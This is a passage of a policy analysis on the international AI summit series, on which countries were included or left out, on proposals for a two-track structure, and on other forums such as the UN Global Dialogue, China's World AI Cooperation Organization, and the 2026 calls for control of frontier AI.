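A country may also be missing from a list of endorsers by choice. The Paris statement mentions participants from over 100 countries, but the official list of endorsers has only 58. The two most conspicuous absences, the United States and the United Kingdom, were deliberate. In New Delhi, roughly 28 countries seem to have taken part without endorsing anything. Some may have disliked the text, and others may have seen no point in signing something so vague. Nigeria endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, in Seoul and in Paris but not the one in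 New Delhi. It knew about the summits and had its own AI policy, so a missing invitation or a lack of staff is unlikely to be the reason.

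## Arguments for and against a small leading group

Most countries' absence from the early summits matters only if a larger group would have reached fairer or more effective agreements. People disagree about who should settle the questions on frontier AI and whether other countries should join at the start or later, but hardly anyone in this debate wants every government to take part in every decision.

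### Who bears the costs

Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, criticised the Bletchley guest list on a London School of Economics blog in the week of the summit. He argued that AI depends on workers and natural resources around the world, so a summit of a few countries could not be truly global. He had spoken to residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile, who were fighting a planned Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water a second in an area with a severe drought. His other examples were Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling data to train AI, and indigenous communities in South America who saw flamingos and trees disappear as lithium mining used up water.

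None of this counts as misuse or loss of control, the two risks Britain had chosen. Lehuedé thought the focus on "hypothetical and apocalyptic scenarios" reflected the interests of the AI industry and left out harms people were already suffering.

Lehuedé's examples are stronger criticisms of the agenda than of the guest list. Chile and Kenya both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't mention data centres' water use or data labellers' pay. A bigger role for Chile's government might not have helped the residents of Cerrillos, since governments often want the investment from data centres. Researchers could have raised the subject. Lehuedé belonged to a state-funded group at three Chilean universities, and almost half of the group's members studied AI's environmental effects, but no Chilean university or campaign group was on the British guest list.

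Extreme risks displaced present harms at Bletchley because the host had set a narrow scope for a two-day meeting, but it is harder to show that they do so in general. When France and India gave frontier risks less time, AI's energy use got more attention, but much of the remaining time went to investment and adoption. Data labelers don't seem to have gained anything from the change.

Okolo and Raji argue that countries unable to build their own AI come to depend on systems that companies trained mostly on Western data, and that these systems often work badly in local conditions. The companies' choices become standards that everyone else has to follow. The countries with the most investment also gain the most say over the rules, which helps them keep their lead. Okolo and Raji therefore object to inviting governments only after others have drafted the text.

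A seat at a summit would not give a country data centres or engineers, so it would do little to reduce its dependence on other countries' AI systems, but it could help improve those systems. The joint tests that Singapore led found weaker safeguards in languages other than English, and governments are more likely to raise this problem if their citizens use those languages.

### Two failed treaties as a warning

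In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the research group GovAI, Sumaya Nur Adan gave rich countries a more self-interested reason to include others. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and knowledge reaches more people, so rules that only a few countries accept will probably fail eventually. For some risks, such as the publication of software that helps design biological weapons, a single government's failure to prevent it exposes the whole world. Such software needs relatively little computing power, so many countries may already be able to produce it.

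Adan argued that governments are more likely to stay committed if they take part early, and that early agreements made without them may contain wording they can never accept. She cited the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which she thought seemed to have failed because exclusion had caused mistrust.

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) is a close parallel to a small group on frontier AI. OECD members began negotiating it in May 1995, seeking binding rules that any other country could later accept. The G8 Research Group noted that the 29 members accounted for about 90% of the world's foreign direct investment, which made the OECD a logical place for the talks. Most leading AI developers are similarly concentrated in a few countries.

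But the members could not agree among themselves. *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Jackson, 1999), a report for the US Congress, described disputes over the number of exceptions to allow, protection for French and Canadian culture, and an American law that penalised foreign companies for using confiscated property in Cuba. Campaign groups in rich countries used the internet to organise against the draft. The OECD ended the talks in December 1998. *Multilateral agreement on investment* (Neumayer, 1999) also attributed the failure to internal disagreements and opposition from civil society.

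Exclusion did play some part. When France withdrew in October 1998, its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, called for new talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) with "all the players, notably developing countries", European Voice (1998) reported. Canada and some EU governments had also wanted to move the talks there for this reason. American negotiators objected that the WTO was even more unwieldy and that the move would add disputes with developing countries to the existing ones. They had a point, because WTO members later took up investment but dropped it from their main trade negotiations in 2004.

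ACTA supports Adan's argument even less, because it failed within the group that negotiated it, whatever the excluded countries thought of it. Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States negotiated the treaty. Most of them signed it, but it needed six ratifications and only Japan ratified it. The European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 after Europeans who feared for their freedom online protested in the streets.

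In both cases, the decisive opposition came from inside the participating countries. The failures are better evidence for including campaign groups and parliaments than for including more governments. They also count against the view that a small group of similar countries will easily agree.

Adan mentioned two cases in which rules from a small group did spread. Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, and over 130 joined a minimum corporate tax that began in the OECD and the G20. Companies outside Europe had to follow the data law to serve European customers, and governments that stayed out of the tax deal risked losing revenue to those that joined. A summit declaration offers no such incentive, so its influence depends more on whether other governments think it fair.

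Adan and Lehuedé warned that excluded countries might turn to China, which was courting developing countries and had backed an AI study group in BRICS, an alliance of large emerging economies. This is plausible, but inviting countries to a summit doesn't prevent them from working through other groups too. China announced its own AI governance initiative about two weeks before it attended the Bletchley summit, and India belonged to BRICS when it hosted the New Delhi summit. Governments can easily join several groups when membership requires little.

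### What a small group can do better

The simplest argument for a small group is that few countries have companies capable of building frontier models, so those countries could reduce much of the risk by adopting sensible rules, without waiting for anyone else. Adan accepted this argument for the time being. It is a good reason for a small group to lead on testing unreleased models, but a weaker reason for it to write rules that must still work when many more countries can build similar systems.

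Small groups may also make faster progress. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco argued that the summits should concentrate on advanced AI because ministers and chief executives had at least six other big yearly meetings on AI and would attend only if this one offered something different. She thought that a broad agenda would divide their attention and produce many promises that nobody could track. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* likewise found some merit in the complaint that subjects other than safety had diluted the second summit.

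Yet the Seoul summit had a wider agenda and produced the most detailed safety commitments of the series. Velasco herself thought that a forum mainly for governments, such as the G7, could not have produced them. Having the right companies there probably mattered more than keeping the agenda narrow.

The number of governments doesn't explain the speed of agreement very well either. At Bletchley, 28 countries settled a declaration in a few weeks, and in New Delhi nearly 90 endorsed one by the end of the summit. But the OECD's 29 members failed to finish an investment treaty in more than three years, because it would have bound them.

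The size of the group may still affect what a declaration contains. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found that the New Delhi Declaration had no accountability or enforcement mechanisms. The Bletchley Declaration had none either, so a smaller group does not automatically produce a stronger text. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) concluded that each summit had made progress, but that the non-binding efforts so far looked small compared with the pace of the technology.

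A third defence is that poorer countries can discuss AI elsewhere. British officials used this argument in 2023 when they left most social harms to other forums, but none of the four international forums they named is open to every country. The argument is stronger now that the UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). But speaking there does not give a government a say in what companies promise at a summit.

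Poorer countries also have reason to be concerned about extreme risks. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, the pandemic would probably do the most damage where there are few hospitals. Safety work in London or Washington could therefore protect people in Cerrillos, and Lehuedé was too quick to dismiss it. But as Adan argued, a shared danger is also a reason for shared decisions. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets the level of risk that it considers intolerable, and in effect it does so for Chileans and Kenyans too.

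### Less safety or a different mix

Kratsios claimed in New Delhi that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Okolo and Raji's survey of those countries' own policies suggests that they contain more about risk than one would expect if their governments agreed with him.

| Regional text | Date | Treatment of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Santiago Declaration, from Latin American and Caribbean governments | October 2023 | Emphasis on human rights, data protection and inequality; no ranking of risks |
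| Guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | February 2024 | Three levels of risk; human control at all times over high-risk systems |
| African Union's continental AI strategy | July 2024 | Risks to the environment; bias and data protection; jobs, gender equality and access; African values, including democracy and indigenous knowledge |

Some national proposals were stricter than anything Britain wanted in 2023. A Mexican bill would require a regulator's approval before anyone deployed an AI system. A Chilean bill has a category of unacceptable risk, and a Brazilian one combines risk assessments with penalties. These were only bills, and legislators can propose rules that a government would never enforce. Still, they are consistent with Latin American governments' support for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

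Researchers who want more attention to inequality don't usually ask for less attention to safety. Alanoca and Okolo regretted that the summits had moved away from both governance and safety. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, treated safety and fair access as parts of the same problem.

The evidence suggests a different mix of concerns, in which frontier risks are a fairly small part. According to Okolo and Raji, the African strategy covers the misuse of AI for disinformation, but loss of control and biological attacks are not among its main concerns. An African government might agree that these risks matter and still rank them well below pollution from data centres or job losses.

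Some of these governments may want fewer limits on the spread of AI technology than safety advocates propose. Adan warned that an emphasis on stopping that spread could look like an obstacle to economic development. Limits on powerful open models, for example, would take away a cheap way for poorer countries to catch up. A group made up only of countries that already have advanced AI could easily overlook that loss.

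### The two-track plan

Velasco and colleagues proposed the most detailed compromise in a memo on the future of the series, published a week before the Paris summit. Their proposal would divide each summit into two tracks.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Governance of advanced AI | Use of advanced AI in the public interest, and its wider effects on society |
| Countries | A core group that meets set criteria | A wider group, invited by the host or proposed by the core group's committee |
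| Who sets the agenda | A committee of the core countries | The host |
| Place of political declarations | The main focus | Not a priority, though other results are possible |
| Choice of future hosts | Members vote and may bid | No vote and no right to bid |

Leading AI companies would join Track 1, possibly as observers. Three successive hosts would plan together, an idea borrowed from the EU, where three governments share an 18-month programme. Each host would keep the final say over its own summit's results. Members would choose hosts two years ahead, and the core group would hold a technical meeting between the yearly summits.

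The plan also includes a small secretariat, with some staff who would stay on from one summit to the next and others added by each host. Velasco and colleagues rejected a large independent office for now because it would cost more and reduce the host's freedom. They also thought it would be politically difficult to place a secretariat inside an existing organisation. China, for example, is not an OECD member and might not trust a secretariat there.

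Some of the 30 authors had a stake in the early summits. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on Bletchley and was one of its two chief negotiators for Seoul. Don Wallace worked on policy at Google DeepMind. People who helped run small meetings may well overrate them. But Adan is also an author, and the memo includes a warning that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

The paper acknowledges that a small group would probably lose legitimacy, its main weakness, and that critics would see "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else. It therefore proposes keeping the group small for one subject and opening the rest of the summit.

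### Testing the plan on its own list

Velasco and colleagues named the EU and 15 countries as possible members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list adds five countries to the ten that met on the second day at Bletchley. With China and India, the group would be much less Western than the one that discussed testing in 2023. Only four of the 15 countries are mainly English-speaking. But the list includes no country from Africa or Latin America.

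A shortage of frontier developers can't explain that gap. Only six of the 15 countries had a company among the 16 that accepted the Seoul commitments, and a seventh, Britain, had Google DeepMind. The other eight, including Australia, Italy and Spain, must qualify in another way. The suggested criteria include expert talent and "established or developing regulatory frameworks". Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Mexico could have made a case under the second, since all four had AI bills.

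Kenya has the strongest claim because it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to work closely with that network. Spain and the Netherlands are not members in their own right. Velasco and colleagues also mentioned geographical diversity as a possible factor in choosing members of the group, but left it out of their final criteria.

The hosting rules would make the gap more serious. Velasco and colleagues wanted the summit to move between regions, with Track 1 countries in each region bidding to host it. Africa and Latin America would have no eligible bidder, so the summit could never go there. Switzerland is not on the list either, so it could not have bid for the 2027 summit, even though Velasco and colleagues wanted neutral hosts that both the United States and China would be willing to visit.

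The list was provisional, and the proposal included regular reviews of the criteria and the addition of members as AI capabilities spread. But existing members would have little reason to admit others quickly, because each new member would dilute their votes on hosts and the agenda. Meanwhile, countries outside the group would use Track 2 to discuss the harms that concern them most, but political declarations would not be the priority there.

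Hosts have since put parts of the plan into practice without the tracks. The next two hosts are known, and the UAE will help to chair the summit before its own. There is still no permanent secretariat, but in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI offers to do some of a secretariat's work by tracking past commitments and holding regular calls about the next summit. This is useful, but Partnership on AI is an American non-profit founded by large technology companies, so governments may not want it to be the only body tracking commitments.

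In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues argued again for two tracks, technical meetings and a more durable secretariat. They feared that growing public engagement would displace sustained work on frontier AI. The New Delhi summit somewhat supports that fear, since only one of its seven themes included safety.

American policy is now a bigger problem for the plan than it was when the memo came out. Dennis and colleagues praised the series as the only AI forum that had involved both the United States and China from the beginning. Track 1 depends on American involvement, because a core group for governing advanced AI makes little sense without the country where most of the leading developers are. Kratsios has since said that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. It might accept technical meetings about testing, as it has in the institute network, but it has shown little sign of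 wanting a 16-member committee to set a political agenda.

### Hubs, votes and money

Okolo and Raji would instead begin by making more countries able to shape an agreement before anyone drafts it. They proposed regional centres for AI governance in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. The centres would train local experts, develop policy and feed their work into international talks. At the international level, they wanted rotating leadership, regional working groups with "real decision-making power", clear measures of inclusion and a way for countries to complain when the system failed them.

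They took rotating leadership from the G7 and G20 and, unlike Velasco and colleagues, reserved no decisions for a core group of leading AI countries. Their proposal is fairer but much less precise. They did not explain which decisions the working groups would take, or what would happen if a regional group and the United States disagreed. A vote on rules for frontier models would achieve very little if the main developer country ignored it.

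The other difficulty is money. Okolo and Raji wanted funds for travel, local research and putting rules into practice, and they asked governments in the Global South to set up many of these funds themselves. They also suggested selling "AI development bonds". Bonds might pay for a data centre that earns an income, but they are a poor way to pay for diplomacy, which earns nothing to repay investors.

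*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a January 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes cheaper suggestions. It recommends a set number of travel grants for campaign groups and academics, early invitations, online participation and live translation. It also proposes a steering committee of governments, companies, academics and civil society to prepare each summit, with a few permanent staff if needed. The grants would help people who cannot afford to attend, and committee seats would give some of them influence over the agenda.

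The same post lists Belgium, Brazil, Canada, India, Kenya, Singapore and Switzerland as possible future hosts, based on a poll of more than 800 people at a conference on AI and law and on the consultation before the Paris summit. Four of the seven would have been ineligible under the two-track plan. Joint hosting would be one way around this restriction. Velasco and colleagues noted that it could pair a richer country with a poorer one and divide the costs, but they did not recommend it because two hosts can disagree and stall.

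A core group can also involve guests early. Before the G7 summit in Evian, France invited countries including India, Brazil and Kenya to join the preliminary discussions, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. This is better than inviting them only to the final ceremony, although G7 members still decide what to do with the guests' advice.

The two-track plan could represent more regions and still keep the leading group small. Its list already includes the EU as an organisation, so it could include the African Union on the same basis. The African Union has a continental AI strategy, and its commission endorsed the Paris statement. ASEAN could make a similar case based on its guide. Latin America has no equally obvious body, but its governments have held their own ministerial summits on AI ethics since 2023 and could choose a country to speak for them. Adding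 these three seats would bring the group to 19, still fewer than the number that agreed the Bletchley Declaration.

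## Other forums: the United Nations, China and smaller coalitions

Every country has a seat in the UN General Assembly, so the UN is the obvious forum for governments that the summits left out. China has offered them another, an organisation it wants to base in Shanghai. Several smaller groups of governments have written their own AI declarations, some stricter than anything the summits have produced.

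### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN advisory body that counted 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives also recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. UN members accepted both ideas in September 2024, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. They settled the details 11 months later in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. Like the summits, the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI.

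The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarise existing research in a report meant to inform governments without telling them what to do.

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list of 40 people, taking account of expertise, geography, gender and governments' nominations. The General Assembly then appoints them. Candidates must declare conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. According to Brookings, the members come from all five UN regions, and the search covered 140 countries.

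The panel's limit on nationality means that Americans and Britons can hold at most four of its 40 seats, whereas American and British institutions employ 22 of the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel's limit applies to nationality rather than employer, so a Brazilian at an American university would count as Brazilian.

Bengio leads both reviews, co-chairing the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. This should help prevent duplication, but it also gives one Canadian scientist a lot of influence over what governments read about AI.

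The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, so no single host controls the agenda as the host of a summit does. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe AI, human rights, open-source models and AI's linguistic effects, but none is specifically about frontier AI.

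UN staff support the panel and the Dialogue from existing budgets. The General Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for extras such as travel for people from developing countries. Donors could gain some influence, but the resolution requires contributions to be public.

### How Washington and London acted at the UN

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so neither the United States nor the United Kingdom voted for or against it. The Trump administration was already in office and could have asked for a vote.

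American opposition became open soon afterwards. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

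The United States was less hostile under Biden. In March 2024 it wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in July China followed with one on helping countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution, and the resolution that set up the panel refers to both.

Britain did not join the United States in voting against the panel. In July 2023, while preparing for the Bletchley summit, it had chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggested that Britain could now help middle powers make their AI rules compatible, because it is strong in safety research, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and has ties to many developing countries through the Commonwealth. This role would be more modest than Sunak's aim of making Britain the home of global AI regulation, but probably more realistic.

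### What the first Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Brookings called it the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members sat with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Sending an adviser suggests limited US interest, although the EU's speaker was also an official rather than a politician.

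The organisers had consulted people for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

Judging by this result, a forum where all governments had an equal say would probably spend less time on safety than Bletchley did, as critics of the early summits wanted. But most of the groups outside government, which those critics also wanted to include, would have asked for more attention to safety. The groups in the consultation chose to respond, so they may not represent their sectors, and "safety" there can cover anything from biased software to loss of control.

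The scientific panel presented its preliminary report at the meeting, estimating that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel attributed the AI divide to unequal ability to influence how companies develop AI, as well as to unequal access to AI. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

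Governments did not negotiate a declaration. According to Chatham House, the main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Smaller groups of countries could work on shared problems, such as pooling computing power or detecting deepfakes, and others could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested reaching basic compatibility by 2027, with common terms, similar risk categories, shared incident reporting and testing in several languages.

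These goals are sensible, and testing in several languages would address a weakness that the AI safety institutes found in their joint tests. But Chatham House accepted that the plan could not bind the United States or China. At a Brookings meeting later in July, some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

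The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should be a better test. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Any resulting text will be harder to write than the co-chairs' summary of the first meeting, because the United States could object to it. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one further session. The General Assembly can extend the mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

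### A framework within a year

Frontier AI became a bigger subject at the UN in autumn 2026. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bengio briefed a high-level Security Council meeting. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

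Two months later, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. No summit in the main series had used "safety" in its name since Bletchley. More than 250 delegates attended, including people from technology companies and AI safety bodies, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the delegates that a country unable to understand and supervise AI systems could not protect its people.

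At the close of the summit on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments a year to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and asked that it have credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He wanted countries to have independent ways of evaluating powerful systems and to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework would involve common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

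The Bridgetown participants combined this with demands that would have fitted the New Delhi summit. They asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. They also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Concern about frontier safety therefore extends beyond the governments of rich countries, though safety proposals win support more easily when the same text includes an offer of computing power.

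A year is very little time for UN members to agree on oversight of companies that are mostly American, especially when the US government rejects global governance of AI. They took 11 months just to agree on the rules for a panel that gives no policy advice and a meeting that makes no binding decisions. Guterres will not be there to press them, because he leaves office at the end of December 2026 (UN News report, via allAfrica, 2026). The deadline may still be useful if it gives the next Dialogue something specific to discuss.

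### What China offers

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing meeting of countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. In the initiative, China argued that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. China opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back, called for a larger voice for developing countries, and supported discussion of an international AI institution within the UN. It also wanted AI to remain under human control and supported testing systems according to their risk.

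Much of this would appeal to governments that Britain had not invited to Bletchley. It also served China's interests. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before the announcement, and any principle against obstructing other countries' AI development would count against those controls.

After the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity in 2024, China turned to practical help. With Zambia, it set up a group of interested countries at the UN, and it has run training workshops for foreign officials. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models. A ministry with little money may find such a model more useful than a seat at a summit, although it still needs computers and staff to run the model.

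The most ambitious Chinese plan is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Pacific Rim countries, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, at the next Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation.

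China has at least as much control over the agenda of these forums as Britain had at the first summits. It proposed the organisation, expects to host its headquarters, and runs the yearly conference where governments discuss it. Five Chinese ministries helped organise the 2026 conference, and China's economic planning agency published an action plan there for AI cooperation in eight areas, from computing to security. Most of the programme was about industry, with more than 300 product launches planned.

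The organisation differs from the Bletchley summit in two ways. Britain invited 27 other countries and kept most of them out of the second day's talks on testing, while China wants a permanent body that countries can join. A permanent organisation can also give its members rights that summit guests do not have, such as votes. Whether these members will get real power depends on the voting rules, the budget and how much of it China pays. The organisation has 29 signatories, about a third as many as the New Delhi Declaration, so most governments evidently did not rush to join.

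The United States has built a rival coalition, Pax Silica, despite its dislike of global governance. It launched the coalition in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Ten partners joined at the second summit in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany and the EU, bringing the total to 24. Britain is also a signatory. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI growth.

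Joining Pax Silica brings a government closer to American technology and investment, much as joining the Shanghai organisation may bring it closer to Chinese technology. Neither is a neutral forum. A government with few chips of its own has more choice with two sponsors than with one, but not necessarily more say over how either sponsor develops AI.

### Africa and BRICS

In the Africa Declaration on AI, from the Kigali summit in April 2025, African governments planned to train workers, build computing infrastructure, share data and set up a council to coordinate the work.

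Kigali is the best example of African governments setting their own AI agenda. Its weakness is funding. The planned African AI fund was supposed to combine public, private and charitable capital, and much of it would have to come from outside Africa, so investors can decide which parts of the agenda go ahead. African governments also had no direct way to influence how foreign companies test frontier models, and most of the declaration was about other subjects.

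Rwanda has since sought contact with companies through the UN's telecommunications agency. In July 2026 Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. According to Brookings, they include heads of state from countries such as Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it gives African leaders access to frontier developers, but mainly to discuss internet access.

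BRICS issued a statement on AI governance at its Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. Brazil, which chaired the group that year, counted 11 members: Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, fairer access to the technology, and respect for each country's right to regulate.

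The statement did not commit BRICS members to a single policy. India later hosted a summit whose declaration left out the UN. Most members seem to use BRICS to state a common position on who should make the rules rather than to write them.

### The calls of autumn 2026

In late 2026, two European-led groups instead wrote short texts about frontier AI and left them open for others to join.

Finland and Norway published the first on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders asked for shared reports of serious incidents and for mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also argued that UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

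The first list had ministers or leaders from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Turkey
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21. The United States, the United Kingdom and China were not on the first list, but other governments have taken up the subject Britain chose for Bletchley. Their text is closer to Bletchley's original purpose than any summit declaration since, and it goes further than Bletchley did by calling for mandatory tests.

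The second text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which is unrelated to the previous year's summit declaration. President Macron hosted the meeting, which about 50 people joined, many by video. Copies of the call differ on the number of signatories.

| | List of 9 November | List of 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
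| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same companies without Sakana AI |

The first list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the second from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain was therefore not among the six countries in the first reports but was on the list a day later. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the things that need urgent results.

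Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Britain again supported a text on AI without the United States, this time on frontier safety, where one would most expect the two countries to coordinate.

The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to provide mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common format.

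Several of these promises leave the companies a lot of discretion. Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The signatories set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. Only five of the 16 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments, which were also voluntary, are on the Paris list.

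That week, more governments signed a separate French declaration on a less contentious subject, protecting children from AI. Dozens of countries joined it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

Britain may soon have another chance to set an agenda, because it will chair the G20 in 2027. After the Paris meeting, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so it is more varied than the group of ten countries that discussed testing at Bletchley, though its membership is still fixed.

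### Breadth and contact with developers

| Forum | Membership | Sponsor | Main subject | Frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | General Assembly; two co-chairs | Civil AI in general | Companies may attend |
| UN Security Council meeting, September 2026 | 15 Council members | Security Council | Security risks of AI | OpenAI and Anthropic gave briefings |
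| Bridgetown summit | Over 250 delegates | Barbados and the UN | Safety and capacity | Technology companies attended |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | China | Cooperation on AI and innovation | Role not yet clear |
| Africa Declaration | 49 African Union members | Rwanda and African partners | Skills, infrastructure and investment | Not parties to the text |
| BRICS statement | 11 countries | Rotating chair (Brazil in 2025) | Access and a central role for the UN | Not parties to the text |
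| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | United States | Supply chains | Companies invited to cooperate on supply chains |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Finland and Norway | Testing and control of frontier AI | Asked to act, but did not sign |
| Paris Call | 9 countries | France | Safety of frontier AI | Signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic |

The forums with the most countries have secured the least commitment from frontier developers. All 193 UN members could join the Dialogue, but its main result was a plan to connect initiatives run by others. Only nine governments backed the Paris Call, but the companies that joined them made promises about shutting down their own models.

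Part of the reason is that diplomacy has traditionally left companies out. R. David Edelman of MIT, who once worked on cybersecurity talks at the UN, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society are not invited. He thought this arrangement suited AI poorly because private companies invented the technology, with a lot of help from universities. He also doubted that international organisations could keep up with AI when national governments already struggle to do so.

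The UN has largely succeeded in giving companies access to its discussions. They can attend the Dialogue, two chief executives briefed the Security Council, and several more sit on the AI for Good commission. Getting companies to make commitments is harder, because they have more reason to make promises to a few governments whose markets or regulations matter to them than to an assembly that cannot regulate them.

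A small group doesn't guarantee commitments either. Google and Meta made safety commitments in Seoul, where 27 countries endorsed the ministers' text, but stayed out of the Paris Call, which had nine countries. Companies also attend large meetings. Many of their leaders went to New Delhi, where the companies made voluntary commitments, although these covered subjects such as testing in many languages rather than limits on frontier models.

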